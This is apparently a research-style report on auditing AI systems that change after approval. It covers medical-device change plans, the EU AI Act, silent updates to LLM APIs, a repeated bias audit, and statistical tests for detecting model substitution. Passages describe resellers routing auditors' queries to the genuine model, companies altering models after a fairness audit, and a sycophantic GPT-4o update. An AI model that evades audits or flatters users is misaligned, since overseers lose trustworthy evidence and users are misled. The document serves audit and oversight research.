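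The scans also date from 2005 to 2018, so the result provides little evidence about newer scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work at IMVARIA, acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation.

The endpoints carried over from the original device can be harder to meet than the non-inferiority margin of 10 points, which is wide for software with a sensitivity of 41%. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients. A new version that found three fewer, a loss of 3.6 points, would probably still count as non-inferior. But a version must find at least 33 to show at the usual 5% level that sensitivity exceeds 30%, so one that found two fewer than version 1 would fail.

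### Few devices have a plan

Most makers do not use change plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Health Forum) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan.

The researchers also checked what the public can learn about each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. Even when a public summary includes a protocol, an outsider may be unable to repeat the test, because FDA lets makers leave out trade secrets. IMVARIA, for example, treats the full design and training procedure of Fibresolve as proprietary.

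*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The two studies evidently selected devices differently, but in both, at least five out of six devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers have not been identified. One likely reason is that a maker has to know, when it applies, what it will later want to change. Preparing a plan also takes work, which is wasted if the maker never uses the plan.

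### How small losses add up

No test on a limited number of patients can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one. A non-inferiority test therefore has to allow some loss of performance, and if each version is compared only with the one before it, the same loss is allowed again with every update.

Suppose Fibresolve's plan had no fixed endpoints, only the 10-point margin, and measured it against the latest version. Each update finds three fewer of the 83 patients than the last:

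| Version | Patients found | Sensitivity | Change from last version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 41.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 31 | 37.3% | −3.6 points | −3.6 points |
| 3 | 28 | 33.7% | −3.6 points | −7.2 points |
| 4 | 25 | 30.1% | −3.6 points | −10.8 points |
| 5 | 22 | 26.5% | −3.6 points | −14.5 points |

Each update would probably pass when compared with the version before it, yet version 5 misses 12 patients whom version 1 would have found. If updates were compared with version 1 instead, version 3 would probably fail, because the uncertainty around its 7-point loss would extend beyond the margin. The real plan would stop the decline even sooner, because version 2 in this example falls short of the 33 patients needed for the original endpoint.

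Drug researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a series of proposed updates to medical software under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit errors across the whole series. Rules with such a limit controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates.

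The number of attempts matters as well as the baseline. If a test wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable versions, a maker that submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A separate error limit for each update is not enough. Statisticians have designed certificates whose error limit covers a series of updates.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. The comparison with the original limits the total loss in performance across updates. Without the second comparison, a maker could replace a much better version with one that is only as good as the original.

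US law has a similar protection for competing products. A maker seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan must use the version FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Once FDA clears the updated device in a later submission, makers can use that version for comparison too. Devices can still change through a series of small steps, but FDA then reviews each one.

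### Who assesses high-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as prioritizing emergency calls or screening job applicants.

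The assessor is often the provider itself, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. *Notified bodies* do the outside assessments. These are independent organisations that national authorities designate. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Nevada.

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
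|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring | The provider | December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need a notified body under device law | A notified body, which can combine both assessments | August 2028 |

These dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that the EU adopted in July 2026 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. High-risk hiring software sold in the EU will need a conformity assessment, but not the kind of independent auditor that New York requires.

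*Harmonised standards* are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figures, so the standards will largely determine what assessors check. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and Khan and Saeed wrote in September 2026 that the standards were still evolving. Until suitable standards are available, providers of remote biometric identification cannot use them to avoid assessment by a notified body.

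### Substantial modification and Article 43(4)

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. The AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties.

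Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The provider can therefore retrain the system within the described limits without a new assessment.

The EU approach resembles the US plan, but it does not always involve a regulator. FDA must authorise a plan before the maker can use it. Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software assesses its own system, so it can also write and approve its own list of future changes, though authorities may ask for the documentation later. For a medical device, a notified body would examine the list.

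The Act is also less specific about the tests. It does not state whether a new version must be compared with the original, the latest version or both. Afdideh and colleagues find that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still ambiguous. A provider could set a fixed minimum for performance, as in the Fibresolve plan, or choose a rule that lets small losses accumulate.

Medical devices that use AI must comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts changes approved in advance from a new assessment, but the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. An update that the AI Act allows may therefore still be a significant change under device law and require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the cost and paperwork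 often lead makers to sell a static model.

### The proposed reform of EU device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the Medical Device Regulation. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them a partial solution. A maker can include only changes it can foresee when it applies, and experience in the United States suggests that the flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

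They also point to systems that a plan does not fit well, such as a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new patients, or an AI agent that looks up answers in a medical database that other people update every day. The agent's advice can change even if its maker changes nothing.

Other parts of the proposal would affect how many devices get an outside assessment. Software would start in the lowest risk class, which needs no notified body, and move up according to the seriousness of the medical situation. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to stay in the lowest class, because even non-serious situations appear to put software in a higher one. Hospitals that develop their own software could also share it with other hospitals, under certain conditions, without the assessment that a commercial product needs. Freyer and colleagues warn that companies could use this to avoid the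 normal procedure, by supplying software for which a hospital formally takes responsibility.

The proposal originally would have ended the overlap between the two laws by removing medical devices from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus instead lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Negotiators could still return to the original idea.

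Neither the US plans nor the EU exemption gives a device maker control over software it buys from someone else. Khan and Saeed note that many medical AI systems are built on general-purpose models, whose developers may retrain them without any action by the device maker or the hospital. They advise buyers to demand the necessary documentation in the contract, because a device maker that has not done so may be unable to get it later.

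## Language models that suppliers change without notice

Companies that build products on a large language model often rent it from a supplier. Their software sends requests to the supplier's *API* (application programming interface), specifying a model by name. The supplier decides what runs under that name, runs it on its own computers and sends back the response. The customer does not have the model's files, so it cannot check their hash as a casino inspector would.

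### What can change behind a name

A language model's response depends on more than its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also lists the supplier's standing instructions to the model, the filters that block misuse, the sources from which the system retrieves information, the settings, and the software and hardware. The supplier can change any of these without changing the model's name. It can also change the *routing*, the rules that determine which computers or which version of the model handle a request. Two customers who use the same model name at the same time may therefore reach different systems.

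In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had just evaluated it could not tell whether their findings still applied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions other cases from that year. Three times, rogue employees or a faulty update altered the instructions under which xAI's Grok answered users of X. At Anthropic, infrastructure faults degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

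Some model names are *aliases*, which point to whatever version the supplier currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat referred to ten successive releases in 19 months. A customer who wants stability can use a *pinned* name, which should always refer to the same snapshot. But pinning may fix only the weights and leave the supplier free to change everything else.

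OpenAI's API can return a *system fingerprint*, a code meant to show which configuration produced a response. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code, covering six model names over two months. None of the names, including the pinned ones, was stable enough to identify a single system.

The company that hosts a model may also not be the one that developed it. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. To save money, hosts may *quantize* a model, or store its weights at lower numerical precision, which can change its responses. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model.

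### A changed service or another model

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the supplier keeps the model but changes how it runs. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. In *product drift*, the supplier serves a different model under the same name or withdraws the model. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google announced in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash.

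How much of an old audit still applies depends on what the supplier changed. If the supplier changed only a filter, an auditor might reasonably repeat only the tests that the filter could affect. If the supplier replaced the model, the old results describe a model that the customer no longer uses. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, because suppliers seldom disclose such changes in the model's responses and may not announce them on their websites either.

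### The same audit on three dates

Facchini studied how long an audit result remains accurate by repeating one audit over 13 months. Each prompt asked a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short startup pitch, and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. In the first two rounds, the startup was always the same language-learning tool, and only the founder's university and name (with matching pronouns) varied.

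Each name signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua), and the other half had attended a less prestigious one in the same three countries. Pairing each of the 36 names with each of the six universities gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, making 5,400 calls per model for each pitch.

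| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
| Total | | | 248,400 |

By the second date, Facchini could repeat the audit on only one of the four original models:

| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI, which hosted it for the study, withdrew it from its shared service on 14 May 2026 |
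| Mistral's mistral-large-2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Google's gemini-2.0-flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available under the same name, with a shutdown planned for 14 January 2027 |

### How GPT-4.1's results changed

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders. Facchini expresses such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual amounts vary. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A year later, the gap had fallen to €12,966 and *d* to 0.37.

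Facchini measured nine effects: elite education, gender, five comparisons of origin and two of the university's country. A joint test of all nine gave *p* = 0.005. If nothing had changed, differences at least this large would appear in about one of every 200 such comparisons.

The evidence for any particular effect is much weaker. The 5,400 calls use only 36 names, and the 150 calls that share a name are not independent evidence about founders in general. Facchini therefore calculated significance at the level of founder names. He also corrected for the number of effects, because nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

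No single effect was statistically significant after this correction. For elite education, *p* rose from 0.084 to 0.585. The preference for French names over white American ones changed the most, falling from *d* = 0.30 to zero, but its corrected *p* was still 0.131.

The *p*-value for the joint result may also be too low, because tests of this kind can underestimate it when there are few independent groups, and 36 names is not many for nine effects. The third audit, five weeks after the second, provides another check. The elite effect was almost the same, at 0.38, so the drop over the year was about ten times as large as the change over five weeks. For three of the nine effects, however, the change over the year was less than twice the change over five weeks.

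The prompts were identical in both years, so they cannot explain the change. OpenAI may have altered the software, filters or default settings, or served a different model under the same name. Facchini could not determine the cause from the outputs alone. The 2025 records don't include the name of the model that responded, so he had to take the name from the code that sent the requests.

### The bias persisted but its size did not

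Models from all five suppliers favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs with the language-learning pitch. In the third audit, which used six pitches, the effect was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini concludes that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that evidence from an audit applies to a single model, and only until the supplier changes it.

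The replacement for DeepSeek-V3.1 shows why an old figure can mislead. The gap below is the advantage of founders from elite universities.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share of founders funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Gap in the amount, funded founders only | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Gap in the amount, all founders | €31,421 | €75,055 |

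Across all founders, the bias more than doubled, because in the new model it mostly took the form of denying funding to the disfavored founders. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would conclude that the bias had shrunk by two thirds.

Over five weeks between September and October 2026, the elite effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, though the model's name didn't change. The increase remained significant after the correction. Facchini ran each model only once on each date, so he cannot say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

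The study covers a single task, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. He also does not argue that favouring elite universities is unfair. Still, the results suggest that after a model changes, regulators can rely on an earlier test more safely for the direction of a bias than for its size. A rule with a numerical limit, such as the four-fifths rule in hiring, depends on the size.

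### How much notice suppliers give

Facchini also read the documentation and contracts of the five suppliers and Together AI in October 2026.

| Supplier | Minimum notice before retiring a standard model | Notice in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not yet applicable |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not recorded |
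| Google | None | 3.5 months |

In both cases that Facchini could check, the supplier gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason for shortening it. The promises are in documentation that the suppliers can edit. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all let the supplier change or discontinue the service. Even six months' notice is only half the year for which New York employers may rely on a bias audit.

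### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined what suppliers tell the public about changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. Each yes-or-no question is worth up to one point and each numerical question up to three, for a maximum of 37. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently.

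The mean was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| Practice | Suppliers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts dates or version numbers in model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to pin an exact version | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| Identifies the exact version used in a safety evaluation | 1 |
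| Lets outsiders link a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 illustrates the last two rows. It gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which dated version OpenAI evaluated, so an auditor cannot match the results to the model that customers use. Anthropic names the exact version, but outsiders cannot confirm that it produced a given response. Some of the scores Anthropic reports for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions.

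A supplier can therefore score well overall despite an important gap. Cohere came second with 22 points, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking. The scorecard also measures only what suppliers disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models more often or behaves dishonestly.

Suppliers could identify model versions better. The hosting company Replicate, for example, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers must still trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, unless they can obtain cryptographic proof that it did.

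### Comparing samples of outputs

Without such a proof, outsiders can look for changes in a model's responses. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. The study drew attention to the problem, but it needed thousands of queries and compared versions that OpenAI had publicly labelled as different.

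Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a tester cannot detect a change by asking the same question twice. The tester has to compare two sets of responses and decide whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts, such as the beginnings of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
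2. The tester collects about ten responses to each prompt from the service and ten from a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights, or the same service on an earlier date.
3. A program compares the responses position by position and counts the matches. If both sources run the same model, responses from different sources should match about as often as responses from the same source.
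4. The program shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a change.

The test typically detected 77.4% of the changes that Gao and colleagues introduced, such as quantization, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly all replacements of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters.

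In the summer of 2024, Liang and his colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave different responses from those produced by the weights Meta had published. False alarms could not explain this, because the test had a false alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one would be expected among 31 services. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, though he and his colleagues did not share the work with any supplier before publication.

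### Cheaper ways to monitor a model

An audit that costs under $1 becomes expensive if the tester repeats it every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that uses more of the information the model produces. Before choosing each *token* (a word or part of one), a language model calculates a probability for every token it could choose. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. The tester sends the letter "x", records the probabilities for the first token of the response, and checks whether their averages have shifted.

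This method works only on services that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers. In a 2026 study, they removed this limitation by searching for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely to start the response. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input's first token varies. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

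The table shows the cost of checking one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Accuracy is the chance that the method gives a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
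| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 0.9 |

The model equality test scores poorly here because the researchers included changes as small as a single step of further training. They tested border inputs on a different set of models, on which a modified equality test reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

Taking more samples reduces false alarms for border inputs. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples from an unchanged model will all show the same token 2 × (½)³ = 25% of the time, wrongly suggesting a change. With ten samples, this falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues used only three samples but combined up to five border inputs, and they reported a change only if it lasted at least four days.

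Both methods found changes in commercial services. With log probabilities, the researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. When they asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. With border inputs, the researchers found eight changes in 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

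### Resellers that substitute a cheaper model

Resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, can make money by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied the substitution of smaller, quantized and older models. They showed that simple comparisons of outputs can fail, because responses depend on the settings and the supplier's software as well as on the model.

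*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a supplier has substituted a different model. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, even when the prompt tells it to choose at random, and this pattern serves as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 once the tester had a fingerprint of the genuine model.

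A supplier trying to avoid detection might replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that detected substitution when the model was replaced for 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries that cost a matter of cents. The test also stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services in the trial.

All these tests are vulnerable to the trick Volkswagen used. A reseller that recognises an auditor's queries can send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheap one. Auditors can make this harder by varying their queries and mixing them with ordinary requests.

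### Why a detected change does not show a breach

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour for a year, would raise about 438 false alarms on a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change in log probabilities only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

A real change may also have a harmless cause, such as new hardware, which can alter the probabilities slightly without any change to the weights. Miao and colleagues found that different settings could make an unchanged model fail their test. Log probability tracking cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. Its developers argue that suppliers should disclose both, because either can affect users.

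Even if the supplier has replaced the model, it may have had the right to. The contracts Facchini read allow changes, and the supplier may have announced this one. But a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model charges for something it does not provide.

A change in responses does not mean that the system fails its requirement. Suppose an auditor finds that hiring software has an impact ratio of 0.85, and an update raises it to 0.90. A sensitive test would detect the update, even though it made the software fairer. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how far apart two services' outputs were and how much their accuracy on programming tasks differed.

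*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing the model equality test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

An auditor has to repeat the original audit on a changed system to find out whether it still complies. A monitor that makes few calls to the model can show when this is worth doing. Facchini's audit took 5,400 calls per model, more than 20 times as many as the test for resellers. Auditors should also save a reference set of responses on the day of the audit, because they cannot collect one after the supplier withdraws the model.

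### Three triggers for action

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with three triggers that are more specific, each with its own consequence for the supplier.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set limit, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Carry out a full new evaluation |
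| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move past a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The supplier changes a part such as the instructions, filters, routing or tools | Record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed period |

A new safety filter would set off the component trigger even if nobody noticed a difference in the responses. If the filter also changed how often the model refused requests, it could set off the capability trigger and require a full evaluation.

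Only the supplier knows for certain when it has changed a component, so the component-change trigger depends on the supplier's honesty. Outsiders can check for drift themselves with the methods described above. The capability trigger is partly circular, because someone must test the model to find out whether it needs a full test. Running a short set of benchmark questions after every known change would be a workable compromise, though it could miss a dangerous capability that the questions do not cover.

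Abraham and Bucknall offer their limits only as examples and do not specify how large a change should count. They also think suppliers might tune their models to the benchmark, a risk that rotating the questions or keeping them secret would reduce.

Facchini suggests triggers that customers can use without waiting for a new law: a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a changed fingerprint. The first two clearly justify a new audit. Ristea and Mavroudis found OpenAI's fingerprints unstable, so they would probably change too often for a full audit each time, but a change could prompt a quick comparison of outputs.

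Suppliers' contracts may hinder such checks. Six of the nine suppliers on the scorecard restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research.

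## Mathematical and cryptographic ways to audit a changing model

Comparing outputs can reveal that a supplier has changed its model, but not whether the new model still meets the requirement. Some researchers have therefore looked for audits whose conclusions remain valid after a change. Others use cryptography or special hardware to prove which model produced an answer, without revealing the model.

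### A model that keeps its audited answers

Suppose a company uses a model to choose which applicants to interview, and a regulator checks whether the model treats men and women alike. A common measure is *statistical parity*, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. If the model selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the gap is 20 percentage points.

The regulator has only black-box access and asks for the decisions on four of eight applicants. After the audit, the company replaces the model.

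| Applicant | Group | Audited | Model at the audit | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Man | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| B | Man | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| C | Man | No | Accept | Accept |
| D | Man | No | Reject | Accept |
| E | Woman | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| F | Woman | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| G | Woman | No | Accept | Reject |
| H | Woman | No | Reject | Reject |

The first model accepts half of the men and half of the women, so the gap is zero. The second accepts three of the four men and one of the four women, a gap of 50 percentage points. A regulator who repeats the audit on the same four people will get the same answers.

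Random sampling is still a good way to measure the current model. By testing 1,000 random men and 1,000 random women, an auditor can estimate the gap between the two groups to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many people apply. But *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the auditor samples half of one group and estimates the gap accurately, and the company can still change it by up to 50 points afterwards.

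### Questions that pin down the model

Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate stays accurate to within a chosen tolerance for every model the company could switch to without changing any answer given during the audit. The auditor must know what class of models the company uses, such as linear models, and the company must stay within that class.

In a simple case, a lender accepts everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off. If there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, the auditor can ask about the middle score, then the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions are enough to find the exact cut-off (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Only that cut-off fits all the answers, so the auditor can calculate the gap from the applicants' scores, and the company cannot change the gap without contradicting its answers.

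For more complicated classes, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game. The auditor always asks the question that leaves the fewest further questions in the worst case, and stops when all the models that fit the answers so far have nearly the same gap. No deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the best question is usually too slow, so they also designed a faster approximation that needs somewhat more questions.

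The drawback is that the lender in the example cannot raise its cut-off by even one point, even for a good reason such as a rise in unpaid loans. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) makes the general objection that the number of questions grows with the number needed to reconstruct the model, so a company that must preserve every answer can hardly change the model at all.

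### Models flexible enough to fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that choosing questions cleverly does not help an auditor when the class of models is flexible enough. If the class contains a model for every possible set of decisions, an auditor who learns the decision about one applicant learns nothing about the decision for any other.

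Let *a* be the share of men whose decisions the auditor has checked, and *b* the share of women. If a gap in favour of men counts as positive and one in favour of women as negative, the range of gaps that the company can still reach is

2 − (*a* + *b*).

In the table of applicants, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, so the range is 1, or 100 points, from 50 points in favour of women to 50 in favour of men. Checking 10% of each group leaves a range of 180 points out of a possible 200, and reducing it to 10 points would require checking 95% of each group. Only the number of cases from each group matters, so no strategy can do better than a random sample of the same size. An auditor who does not know the class of models has the same problem, because any model is possible.

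Most real models are less flexible than this. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They used three datasets and assumed the auditor had checked 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons left the company little room to change the gap. On two of the three datasets, the most flexible models left the company nearly as much room as possible. Tree-based models are often the most accurate on data in tables, so a company can have a good reason to use a model that is hard to audit. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to require more than black-box access.

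An auditor who can guess what the company wants does somewhat better than one who checks decisions at random. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how far a company can widen an existing gap after an audit of limited size. Suppose a model accepts 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and the company wants to favour men further by reversing the 400 rejections of men and the 400 acceptances of women. If the auditor checks 200 of these decisions, the company can still reverse the other 600, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 80. After a typical random check of 100 men and 100 women, it could widen the gap to 92 points.

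This is consistent with the result of Godinot and colleagues. The company could still reject every man and accept every woman despite the 200 targeted checks, so the full range is still 180 points. The checks would also be a misleading sample for estimating the current gap. Verma and colleagues show that if the sample must also give an accurate estimate, the company has more room to widen the gap.

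### Declaring the next model in advance

Ajarra and Basu let the company change individual answers, as long as the gap stays the same. The company declares a *strategic class*, the set of models it may switch to, much as a medical device maker describes future changes in a change plan. The auditor needs a random sample of the current model's decisions but doesn't need to know what kind of model made them.

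A class is *weakly auditable* if the auditor can reliably estimate the gap and find a model in the class that matches it about as closely as possible. It is *strongly auditable* if the auditor can identify exactly which models in the class preserve the gap. The company could then choose the most accurate of those models.

Every finite class is auditable in both senses. For a weak audit of a class with *F* models, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, the sufficient number of cases is on the order of

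(18/ε²) × ln(8*F*/δ).

Taken at face value, the formula gives about 86,000 cases for 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%. For a million models it gives about 136,000, so making the class a thousand times larger adds less than 60%. Estimating one model's gap equally well takes only about 1,500 cases. The formula requires many more because the sample must be accurate for every model in the class at once, in the worst case.

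Many classes are infinite, such as linear models, whose weights can be any numbers. Learning theory measures the flexibility of such a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Straight lines dividing points on a plane have a VC dimension of three. Ajarra and Basu introduce a smaller measure, the *SP dimension* (for statistical parity), which ignores differences that do not affect the gap.

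There are eight ways to accept or reject two men and one woman, but these produce only five different gaps: 100 or 50 points in favour of men, zero, and 50 or 100 points in favour of women. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of distinct patterns, here log₂ 5, or about 2.3. An infinite class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible.

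A strong audit of an infinite class is generally intractable. Ajarra and Basu instead draw models at random from the class to estimate what they call the *prospect ratio*, the share of models in the class that preserve the gap. This gives the company an idea of how much freedom it has, but not a complete list of permitted models.

The experiments tested the method on predictions of reoffending and of students' exam results. The original model was a logistic regression, and the company could replace it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated share of suitable replacements was within half a percentage point of the true share. The error in the estimated gap is less clear, because the paper's text puts it below the tolerance of 0.005 but its table gives 0.023 for reoffending and 0.008 for exam results.

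The guarantees described so far require different knowledge from the auditor and different promises from the company:

| Audit | What the auditor must know | What the company must do | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Decisions on a representative sample, with each person's group | Answer honestly | The gap of the tested model only |
| Manipulation-proof | The current class of models, the population and each person's group | Stay in the class and keep every audited answer | Any later model has nearly the same gap |
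| Weak | A representative sample and the class of future models | Install the model the auditor found | The gap stays as close as the class allows |
| Strong | The same as for a weak audit | Choose a model from the auditor's list | The same, for every model on the list |

A weak or strong audit preserves the gap whether or not it is acceptable. If the current model favours men by 20 points, so will its approved replacements. The guarantee also holds only if the same kinds of people keep applying.

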